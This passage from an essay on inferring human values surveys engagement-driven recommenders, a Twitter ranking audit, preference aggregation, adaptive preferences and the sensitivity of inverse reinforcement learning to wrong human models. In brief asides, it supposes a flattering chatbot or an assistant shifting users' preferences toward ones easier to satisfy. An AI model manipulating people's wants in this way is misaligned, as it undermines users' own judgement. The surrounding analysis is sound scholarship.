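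Online platforms choose what to show people largely by predicting what they will click on, watch or reply to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest loves the chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been the right thing to do.

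Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. The user sees one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
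- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks System 1, which then moves straight on to the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

A visit has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user remains only for as long as each item hooks System 1, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. System 2 gets nothing from these and loses W on each one. Adding the phases together gives

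expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this. If the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't visit at all.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. The platform can change its content so that it holds System 2's interest for longer, or so that it hooks System 1 more often:

| Content | q | p | Average session (items) | Net benefit |
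|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| More lasting interest | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Much more moreish | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from two items to three. One raises the user's net benefit from 2 to 3 and the other lowers it to 1, but a platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, sessions will lengthen until p reaches 2/3. Just beyond that point, the user quits. The platform will have seen engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly left, which is hard to explain if longer sessions mean happier users.

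Moreish content is not always bad for people. Suppose the more moreish items are also better, so that v = 2 + 2p, while q stays at 1/2. As p rises from 0 to 1/2, the net benefit rises from 2 to 3. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.84 and sessions average more than seven items. A platform that pursued engagement would help its users until p reached 1/2, but it could not tell from session lengths when it had passed that point.

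Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from inferring what people want from what they do, rather than from a desire for profit. The model doesn't show that real platforms are in the harmful range, but they point to experiments in which people who gave up social media for a while seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

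### What Twitter users said they wanted

A more direct test is to ask people about the particular posts that an algorithm picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's page and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

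The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely it predicted the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. Most of its effects, compared with the chronological list, were small or moderate. The table gives them in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Judgement by the reader | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
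|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so a learner that relied on revealed preferences would conclude that they preferred the engagement ranking. People also said they slightly preferred the tweets it chose in general, but not the political ones. The audit therefore supports a limited claim that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want in politics. It doesn't show that the ranking served people badly overall.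 The algorithm's choices made readers a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants may have said in the survey that they disliked angry political tweets because that is the respectable answer. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged each tweet separately, though they would normally have scrolled past many of them. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes of attitude. They note that an experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps.

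In a further analysis, Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had judged and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This list was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less abuse of the reader's own side and about as much abuse of the opposing side. A list based on people's deliberate choices may therefore have suited them better but done little for their opponents.

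When readers wanted several tweets equally, the researchers chose those without hostility to the other side. Adding this goal removed much of the hostility, and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

### Wanting other people to lose

A system that serves many people has to decide what to do when one person's wish is to harm another. A common proposal is to add everyone's preferences up. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace its theoretical support to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and those of the system that acts for them, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose also that people agree about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system must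 then maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued that everyone's preferences should have equal weight. But suppose 20 members of an online group would each gain 1 from watching a stranger's humiliation, and the stranger would lose 10. With equal weights, the total is 20 − 10 = 10, so the system should humiliate the stranger. Each additional spectator would strengthen the case for doing so.

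In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that count towards social utility. He argued that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person doesn't require us to help him hurt another. A malicious person's other preferences still count, because he remains a member of the moral community.

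In a 1986 essay, the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". He distinguished filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out. A right not to be humiliated is an output filter, because it lets the spectators' pleasure count but forbids this way of satisfying it. Their malice could still influence decisions the right doesn't cover, such as how prominently to display an embarrassing but lawful photograph. An input filter would exclude their malice from those decisions too.

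To apply an input filter, a learner has to know why people want things. A shopkeeper may hope that the shop across the road will close because he wants its customers, or because he hates its owner. Either way, he would sign the same petition against its licence. Motives are also unclear in the ultimatum game when players turn down $3 out of $10, which deprives the other player of $7. Harsanyi's rule would discard their preference if they act out of resentment, but many people would want a machine to learn it if they act out of fairness. A filter that can't distinguish these motives may remove moral objections along with spite.

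### Learning to want less

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. If the fox really has stopped wanting grapes, withholding them frustrates no preference. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be a test of justice when an unjust situation may have produced those wants.

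In his work on poverty, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been hungry or ill for years may learn to want only what seems possible, and a measure of satisfied desires will then make them look well off. He cited a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine began there. Women in the region were generally more deprived than men, but almost half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, and hardly any of the widows did. The survey asked about health rather than preferences, but a system that used the answers to decide who needed help would have sent it to the widowers.

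Acting on adaptive preferences can also entrench them. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system asks patients how much they would mind waiting another week. Patients from a district with good clinics answer 6 out of 10, while patients from a district with bad clinics, who have always waited, answer 2. A system that minimizes the total of these scores across delayed patients will give every delay to the second district. Its patients will get even more used to waiting, and their next answers will seem to confirm that the system was right.

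The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that a society should judge people's well-being by what they are able to do and be, whether or not they ask for those abilities. She lists ten central capabilities that everyone should have. Sen agrees that capabilities matter, but he rejects a fixed list because a fulfilling life differs from person to person. Their disagreement would matter to a developer because a system that followed a list instead of what deprived people said would depend heavily on whoever wrote the list.

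People also adjust their wants for good reasons. A footballer with a ruined knee may come to love coaching, and treating her old ambition as her real one wouldn't help her. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person noticing from a deliberate effort to want what is within reach. The footballer's present choices won't show which happened. Similarly, a woman who says she is content with low pay may have stopped imagining anything better, or she may have weighed the pay against a job close to her children.

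### The charge of paternalism

Each of these arguments gives someone the authority to decide that certain wants don't count. Critics call this paternalism and doubt that any planner or learning system has a better standard than people's own choices. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, argues that economists have no empirical basis for dividing what a person does into true preferences and biases.

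He gives the example of someone who wins a competition and can take either €100 or a lottery ticket with equal chances of €0 and €250. Suppose she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. If she sees both prizes as gains, the lottery is worth 0.5 × 250 = 125 on average, so she takes it. If she feels that the €100 is already hers, the lottery means risking it for a chance of €150 more, which is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25, so she keeps the money.

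In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto Prades and Wakker proposed correcting for this by estimating how much extra weight a person gives to losses, then recalculating her preferences without it. The second sum becomes 75 − 50 = 25, so her corrected preference is for the lottery whichever way she looks at the choice.

Sugden objects that neither view of the prizes is correct, and that it is a mistake to ask which of her preferences is true. Expected utility theory requires her preferences to be consistent, but many rankings are consistent, and the theory doesn't identify one of them as hers. Her inconsistency therefore doesn't prove that she made an error.

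He thinks that the method can still be useful if analysts describe it honestly. A health service has to divide its budget by some consistent rule, so it may need to tidy up what citizens say in surveys. It should then present the tidying as its own judgement about how to make public decisions, not as a discovery about what citizens really want. The same applies to a developer who fits a model with a "bias" term and deletes the term before acting. It also applies to anyone who uses the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, which assumes that the preferences of the forward-looking System 2 are the user's true preferences, even though part of her may have wanted to keep watching videos.

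Even a planner who was right about someone's interests might do harm by acting on them. *Be Happy* reviews this objection to nudges, which are ways of arranging options so that people tend to pick the better one. Dieters already know to avoid the confectionery aisle and to keep ice cream out of the house. If someone else arranges their choices, they lose the chance to learn about their weaknesses and find remedies.

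This is a strong case against overriding people, but it doesn't make revealed preferences a neutral standard. *Preferences as fairness judgments* points out that if "preference" simply means "choice", then a value function fitted to choices only predicts behaviour, as a physics formula predicts how a leaf will fall. It gives nobody a reason to bring about what it predicts. To supply one, a critic of paternalism has to say that choices matter because they further people's interests, or because people are entitled to run their own lives. Appealing to interests brings back the question of whether smoking furthers Bob's interests.

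Respect for self-government is a reason to let Bob smoke, but it doesn't oblige anyone to give him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans claim only that the assistant should not promote his habit, which is much easier to defend than interfering with it. Many systems, however, can't avoid influencing what people do. A recommender, for example, has to put something at the top of the page, whatever standard its developers choose.

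### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers and economists judge what is good for a person by her informed preferences, so that she remains the authority. In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A patient with a cold may ask for antibiotics because she believes they will cure her. She would no longer want them if she knew that they don't work on viruses. A doctor who refuses to prescribe them is following her wish to get better, without imposing another goal on her.

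The main objection is that for larger choices there may be no such informed self to consult. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a person can't have first-hand knowledge of every life open to her at once. Living in a closed religious community, for instance, partly consists in not knowing what the outside world offers, so someone who also remembered a career in a big city could not know life in the community from the inside. Even if she could absorb all these experiences, they might change her so much that her tastes would be a poor guide for the person she was before, who had to choose.

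One repair, which the philosopher Peter Railton proposed, is to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want. A traveller who knew everything about a city would have no use for a map, but would advise her ignorant self to take one. This deals with differences in knowledge, but not with cases in which the informed self has come to care about different things, because her advice will then reflect her new values.

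For the same reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. When someone changes her mind because she has learned a fact, her later preference is arguably better. But when her values drift, or an oppressive or addictive environment reshapes them, neither her earlier nor her later preferences are better informed. An assistant that follows her current preferences would have a reason to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

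Bob could know every fact about tobacco and still smoke, so information alone won't settle what he values. Harsanyi's definition can exclude his craving only if we judge that a craving is a state of mind unsuited to rational choice. That seems right, but it is a judgement about how people should choose, and Sugden asks planners to admit they are making such judgements.

Informed preferences are nevertheless more useful as a guide to what is good than as a definition of it. Steinhardt and Evans note that people's decisions tend to fit their values better when they have taken time, consulted experts or tried the options. A learner can give such decisions more weight without claiming to know what anyone would choose with unlimited knowledge, though designing a procedure for reflection is hard.

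### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, even well-informed ones. In their view, a preference is only the result of a person's reasoning. It shows that she ranks one option above another but not why, and without the reasons a system can't tell how she would want it to act in a new situation. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates her options by several values, such as health, beauty or honesty, weighs these values against each other as far as she can, and then acts.

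People sometimes cannot weigh competing values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it ranks the options or treats them as equal even when she does neither. An assistant that relied on those numbers would recommend a country to her, whereas a good human adviser would help her understand the choice and leave it to her.

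One proposal is to align a system with the standards that suit its role. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what the user wants and puts the user's deeper values before a passing request. A good assistant also considers other people. If a user wants to hurt someone in anger, the assistant may try to talk him out of it, and it may refuse to help. The system can then deal with malice without first working out whether a preference is antisocial enough to leave out of a sum of people's preferences.

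Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of RLHF already works this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not what they would like for themselves. Suppose a developer asks people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what would please users, but the developer asked the wrong question if it wanted to know what the chatbot ought to do.

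*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while using AI systems. If success means satisfying the preferences users express, a system can succeed either by respecting their judgement or by changing what they want, as a flattering chatbot might. A developer needs some standard besides satisfaction to tell these apart.

Supporters of the preference-based approach can reply that the standards have to come from somewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on these standards, but don't claim to know what the result would be. They also recognise that social norms can be oppressive. People who have adapted to bad treatment may agree to standards that permit it, and people with something to gain may misreport what they think a good assistant would do, just as they may misreport their tastes.

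A role also doesn't remove the need to learn what a particular person wants. A system can work out from the ideal of a good assistant that it shouldn't push cigarettes on Bob, but not whether he would like help to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to infer each user's preferences, and they treat this as separate from learning how to help. The assistant would use the inferred preferences as evidence about how to serve the person rather than maximise them, so a mistaken inference should do less damage. It would still need a model of how Bob's goals produce his behaviour, and that model can be wrong.

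## How does a wrong model of the person lead to wrong values?

Suppose a music app shows a listener's friends what she plays. She likes one song by 1 unit more than whatever would play instead, so a Boltzmann chooser with b = 1 would play it 73 per cent of the time. But she finds the song embarrassing and plays it only 30 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes she follows the Boltzmann formula works backwards from how often she plays it:

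R = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

The learner infers that she dislikes the song, and more data makes it more confident. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.22 after 100 chances to play the song to about 0.02 after 10,000, but the estimate itself stays near −0.85. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the learner starts out thinking the song is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her, each play multiplies the odds that she likes it by e (about 2.7), and each refusal divides them by e. The odds against her liking it are about 55 to 1 after three plays and seven refusals, and about 3,000 to 1 after six plays and fourteen refusals.

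Hiding a taste doesn't always reverse the sign of the inferred reward. If she played the song 60 per cent of the time, the learner would infer a reward of 0.41, which is too low but still positive. The inferred reward turns negative only if she plays the song less than half the time, and carelessness alone would never cause that. If she chose by coin flip half the time and otherwise followed the formula, she would still play the song 62 per cent of the time.

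*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls errors like this "behavioural misspecification", to distinguish them from statistical errors. A better statistical method wouldn't help with the song, because −0.85 is the value that makes the formula fit her behaviour.

### What the person knew

The listener misled the learner on purpose, but honest people can mislead it just as badly. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner can be wrong about what a person could do, what she knew, or what she was planning. For example, if it wrongly assumes someone can drive, it may infer from her bus journeys that she hates driving.

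In their example of the closed café, the learner is wrong about what a man knows. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that he wants a drink or a walk. If he wants a walk, there is a 50 per cent chance that he will head towards the café. If he wants a drink and knows that the café is closed, the chance is only 2 per cent. A learner that sees him head towards the café and wrongly assumes he knows it is closed will put the probability that he wants a drink at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.5), or about 4 per cent.

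Now suppose the learner thinks there is an even chance that he doesn't know the hours. If he doesn't know them and wants a drink, he would go to the café 90 per cent of the time. The chance that a thirsty man sets out is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46, and the probability that he wants a drink is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.5), or about 48 per cent. An assistant would then have a reason to tell him when the café opens, instead of only recommending a park.

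Even if a learner allows for a person's ignorance, many actions still have several possible explanations. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. A learner that watches keystrokes might infer that a person who keeps forgetting her password intends to keep resetting it.

The learner also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. The blow may not be evidence of what he values. A learner that uses ready-made software to pick out actions in videos will inherit that software's treatment of reflexes, even if no one has considered whether reflexes should count.

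### Putting off a paper

People also fail to do things they care about. Steinhardt and Evans tested how a learner would interpret this by simulating a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. A fully rational person would work on the first day if R were large enough, and otherwise never. This woman waits until the ninth day to do it.

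They compared two learners. One assumed that she was rational apart from some random noise. After watching her wait for six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finished the paper on the last day, the estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed all her behaviour to noise.

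The other learner's model included the possibility that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives much less weight to a reward or cost after even a short delay, but for whom further delay matters less and less. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

A small calculation shows why such a person keeps waiting. Suppose she divides the value of everything, good or bad, by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Doing the work is worth −1 to her, and the paper is worth 5, which she receives two days after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 5/3, or about 0.67, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/4 = 0.75, so she puts it off. Tomorrow she will make the same calculation and put it off again. On the ninth day she can no longer wait, so she works, because 0.67 is better than nothing.

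An assistant that relied on the first learner might remove the paper from her calendar on day six, even though the paper was worth five times the effort. By the time she finished, the assistant would have learned almost nothing about how much the paper mattered to her.

### Ninety-nine boring days

In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of her actions. The true theory, that she puts up with the task for the sake of the goal, could predict all of them, but only if the learner also gets the details right. If the learner misjudges her schedule and gets two days wrong, the true theory's accuracy falls to 98 per cent and the false theory does better.

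Bayes' rule is a better test than counting correct predictions because it also uses the probability each theory gave to what she did. A theory that gave her choice on day 100 a very low probability therefore loses much of its support. Suppose the enjoyment theory gives a 99 per cent chance of the boring task every day, including the last. The probability of the whole record is then 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If the goal theory gives a 95 per cent chance to what she actually does each day, the probability is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0059, so the record favours the true theory. If it gives only 94 per cent, the probability is about 0.0021, and the record favours the false theory.

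A learner that understood a person's goal might predict the details of her behaviour better, since people who study for an exam do it differently from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but they warn that a theory of the underlying mechanism doesn't always predict better than a simpler one. When they wrote, language models that treated text as a chain of words were outperforming models based on grammatical trees. They suggest that a learner could concentrate on the predictions that depend most on a person's goals, such as what she does on day 100.

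However, the learner may not have a record of day 100. An internet company might log months of visits to course notes but miss the exam and the internship that followed. Short records of many people have a different problem. If half of a group is studying today and the other half is not, the two halves may want different things, or they may be at different stages of the same plan.

### Options the person never considered

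A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

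They simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds, where a robot learned from a person's route to a goal worth 2 points. The median loss was zero in every class of mistake they tested. The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could take the best route and also left out routes that the person could take. The average loss in that class was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7, while the average for the other classes was 0.23 or less.

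In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person can take only two routes, both through lava, and picks the one with slightly less. The robot's model of her options omits the other route and wrongly includes several shorter, safer ones. Her choice appears to be the worst one available, so the robot infers that she prefers long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst combination less likely. This advice wouldn't help the shopper, whose robot had already assumed too many.

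### Do small errors stay small?

Nobody expects to write down a perfect human model. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, psychology and artificial intelligence. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate inferred values. If it does, researchers can make progress by improving their models, but if slight errors in the model can produce large errors in the inferred values, the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

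Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a theorem in each direction. The learner uses maximum likelihood to estimate θ, a set of numbers that describes the reward function. They measure the error in the model of the person by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

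The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any human model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The observations are also that person's most likely actions, so the result doesn't depend on observing unusual behaviour.

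In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person makes a single choice of setting on a scale from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 like low settings, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. One person has θ near 0 but greatly overvalues a tiny range of settings next to 1. The range is so narrow that she hardly ever picks a setting inside it, and her overall behaviour is almost the same as the learner's model predicts. But if the learner's only observation falls inside that range, it will infer that her θ is near 1.

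This person's quirk has to coincide exactly with what the learner happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues think such coincidences are unlikely in practice. Their optimistic theorem excludes them:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's policy and the model

The average is over the situations the person actually gets into. The theorem assumes that a unique θ fits the data best, and that both the person's policy and the model are strongly log-concave in θ, with the constant c measuring how strongly. Roughly, this condition means that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. The condition can fail without any strange behaviour. In one small grid, going up is the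 best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

### Testing the bound

Hong and colleagues then checked whether reward errors stayed small under more natural mistakes. In three grid worlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Lava lay on the way, and 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, while others cared too little about later rewards. The learner assumed that they made neither mistake and tried to infer the goal's value. Its error grew as its model diverged further from the person's policy, but less than proportionally.

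The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to work out where the player was trying to land. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

Ten real people also played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation in varying proportions. The learner located the landing pad more accurately as the share of imitation increased. The researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible inference.

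These results are encouraging for cases where people make honest mistakes in simple tasks. In each experiment the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers had specified which number was missing. None of the players had a reason to hide where they wanted to land.

### What each human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate approach the problem from the other side, by working out exactly how a person's behaviour can depart from each standard human model before the inferred reward function goes wrong. They consider two standards of success. An inferred reward function may have the same best policies as the true one, or it may also rank all other policies in the same order. With unlimited data, their 2023 theorems give these conditions for success when the model is wrong:

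| Human model | Best policies are correct if | Ranking of all policies is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The best actions are the ones the person takes most often in every situation | The person follows the same formula with a different b |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple rule | The person puts a different weight on randomness |
| Optimality | Never | Never |

The first condition for Boltzmann rationality also requires that the person takes every action at least occasionally, though Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms wouldn't need this requirement. Assuming that the person acts optimally can't guarantee a correct ranking of all policies, even when the assumption is true, because different reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the others differently.

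The Boltzmann condition explains the two cases of the embarrassed listener. When she plays the song 60 per cent of the time, the learner gets the sign right because playing it is still her most frequent choice. At 30 per cent it no longer is, so the learner gets the sign wrong.

With more than two options, finding the best one may not be enough. Suppose three songs are worth 0, 1 and 2 to a person, so the Boltzmann formula predicts that she will play them about 9, 24 and 67 per cent of the time. She actually plays them 25, 15 and 60 per cent of the time, because the second song embarrasses her. A learner that assumes the formula will correctly identify her favourite but rank the first song above the second. If her favourite becomes unavailable, it will offer her the song she likes least.

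### A discount rate that is slightly wrong

All the standard models also include a discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. The 2023 theorems guarantee correct values only if the learner has exactly the right rate. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct rate to give a nearly correct reward function, but left this for later work.

In the worst case, even a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to large errors in the learned values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that a learner that assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The proof covers every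 environment except those in which the person's actions don't affect what happens next.

Suppose Mia and Tom each choose between staying in, which is worth 2, and going out, which brings one reward tonight and another tomorrow. Both multiply tomorrow's reward by 0.9.

| | Tonight | Tomorrow | Going out, at 0.9 | Going out, at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Tom | 900 | −999 | 0.9 | 10.89 |

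Going out is worth 0.9 to both, so under the Boltzmann formula with b = 1 they both stay in 75 per cent of the time. A learner can't tell them apart and will infer the same reward function for each. If it assumes that people discount at 0.89, then at that rate Mia should stay in and Tom should go out, so whatever it infers will be badly wrong for at least one of them. Judging the result at 0.9 doesn't remove the problem, because many reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well at 0.89 favour different choices at 0.9.

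Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about where actions lead. For example, two people might be walking on ice, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One gets 1 point wherever they land, and the other gets −1 for going straight and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per step to the right, so they behave alike. A learner that doesn't account for the ice can't tell them apart, although on dry ground the second person would rather not step right.

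A third theorem concerns small changes in behaviour from any cause. It applies to any human model in which a slight change in rewards changes behaviour only slightly, including Boltzmann rationality. In that model, someone who prefers playing a song to not playing it by a reward of 0.01 plays it 50.25 per cent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference plays it 49.75 per cent of the time. A tiny change in behaviour can therefore make one look like the other, even though they rank the two options in opposite order.

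This case is not alarming in itself, because neither person would mind much which song came on. But considering only reward functions with large values would not exclude it. Adding 100 to the value of every option makes the values large without changing anyone's behaviour or the 0.01 difference between the options.

### Why the results disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that more accurate models of people will lead to more accurate inferred values, while Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to small errors in those models. Both conclusions can be right because their theorems concern different things.

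Unlike Skalse and Abate, Hong and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large even when the inferred rewards rank policies correctly, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. It can also be tiny when the ranking is reversed, as with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01. A bound on squared distance therefore doesn't ensure that acting on the inferred values is safe.

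They also consider different ranges of reward functions. In the grid worlds, the learner knew everything except the value of the goal, which it assumed was between 1 and 4. This ruled out a person like Tom, with 900 tonight and −999 tomorrow. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such people could avoid some of their negative results. For example, a wrong discount rate may do no harm in an environment where only a single step ever earns a reward. But anyone who restricts the possibilities has to be sure they still include the person's real values, which is much harder for human values in general than for the location of a landing pad.

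Finally, the optimistic theorem is about the average error over possible sets of data, while Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee for every reward function it might face. One bad pair, such as Mia and Tom, is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the learner does well with almost everyone. Skalse and Abate suggest that a more probabilistic analysis might give milder results.

Their result is therefore easy to overstate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises their earlier work as showing that a wrong behaviour model almost always produces incorrect reward functions. This is fair if "incorrect" means that the ranking of policies is not exactly right. But the result doesn't show that the errors are usually large, or even that the learner usually gets the best policy wrong.

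### Which results cover concealment?

The 2023 condition for Boltzmann rationality applies to deliberate concealment because it concerns only what a person does, not why. If hiding a preference makes a worse action the most frequent one in some situation, the learner is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. Concealment will often have this effect, since someone pretending to dislike something usually has to avoid it more often than not.

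The optimistic theorem also covers some concealment, but its guarantee is then too weak to be useful. Suppose the listener plays every song as though it were worth 1.85 less to her than it is. Her behaviour still meets the log-concavity condition over a limited range of rewards. For the song worth 1, the divergence between her real policy and the model is about 0.40. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, c is at most about 0.2, so the bound on the squared error is at least 2/0.2 × 0.40 = 4. The actual squared error is 1.85², or about 3.4, which is within the bound, but even a bound of 4 allows any inferred value from −1 to 3 for this song.

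If she hides only the songs she loves, the theorem doesn't apply. As a song gets better, she refuses it less often at first, then more often once she likes it enough to be embarrassed. Log-concavity rules out this kind of reversal.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar limit. It assumes that a reward function close to the person's own would explain her behaviour. Under that assumption, the learned reward function carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from ordinary estimation error. The assumption fails for the listener, because her behaviour perfectly fits a reward function in which the song is worth −0.85, while its actual value to her is 1.

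Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem involves an adversary who has to place her quirks exactly where the learner will look and behave normally everywhere else. They set it aside because ordinary biases don't aim at the learner's weak points. People who hide things sometimes do aim at them, so the theorem might seem the most relevant to dishonesty, but the listener doesn't need such precision. She just plays the song less often, and her behaviour is then far from what the model predicts.

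The learner may also have misunderstood what the listener was choosing between, as the host did when her guest praised the stew. If being seen to play the song lowers its value to the listener by 1.85, then −0.85 is the correct value for playing it in front of her friends. But an app that used this value to choose music for her to hear in private would leave out a song she would have enjoyed.

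## Would a perfect predictor of human behaviour be enough?

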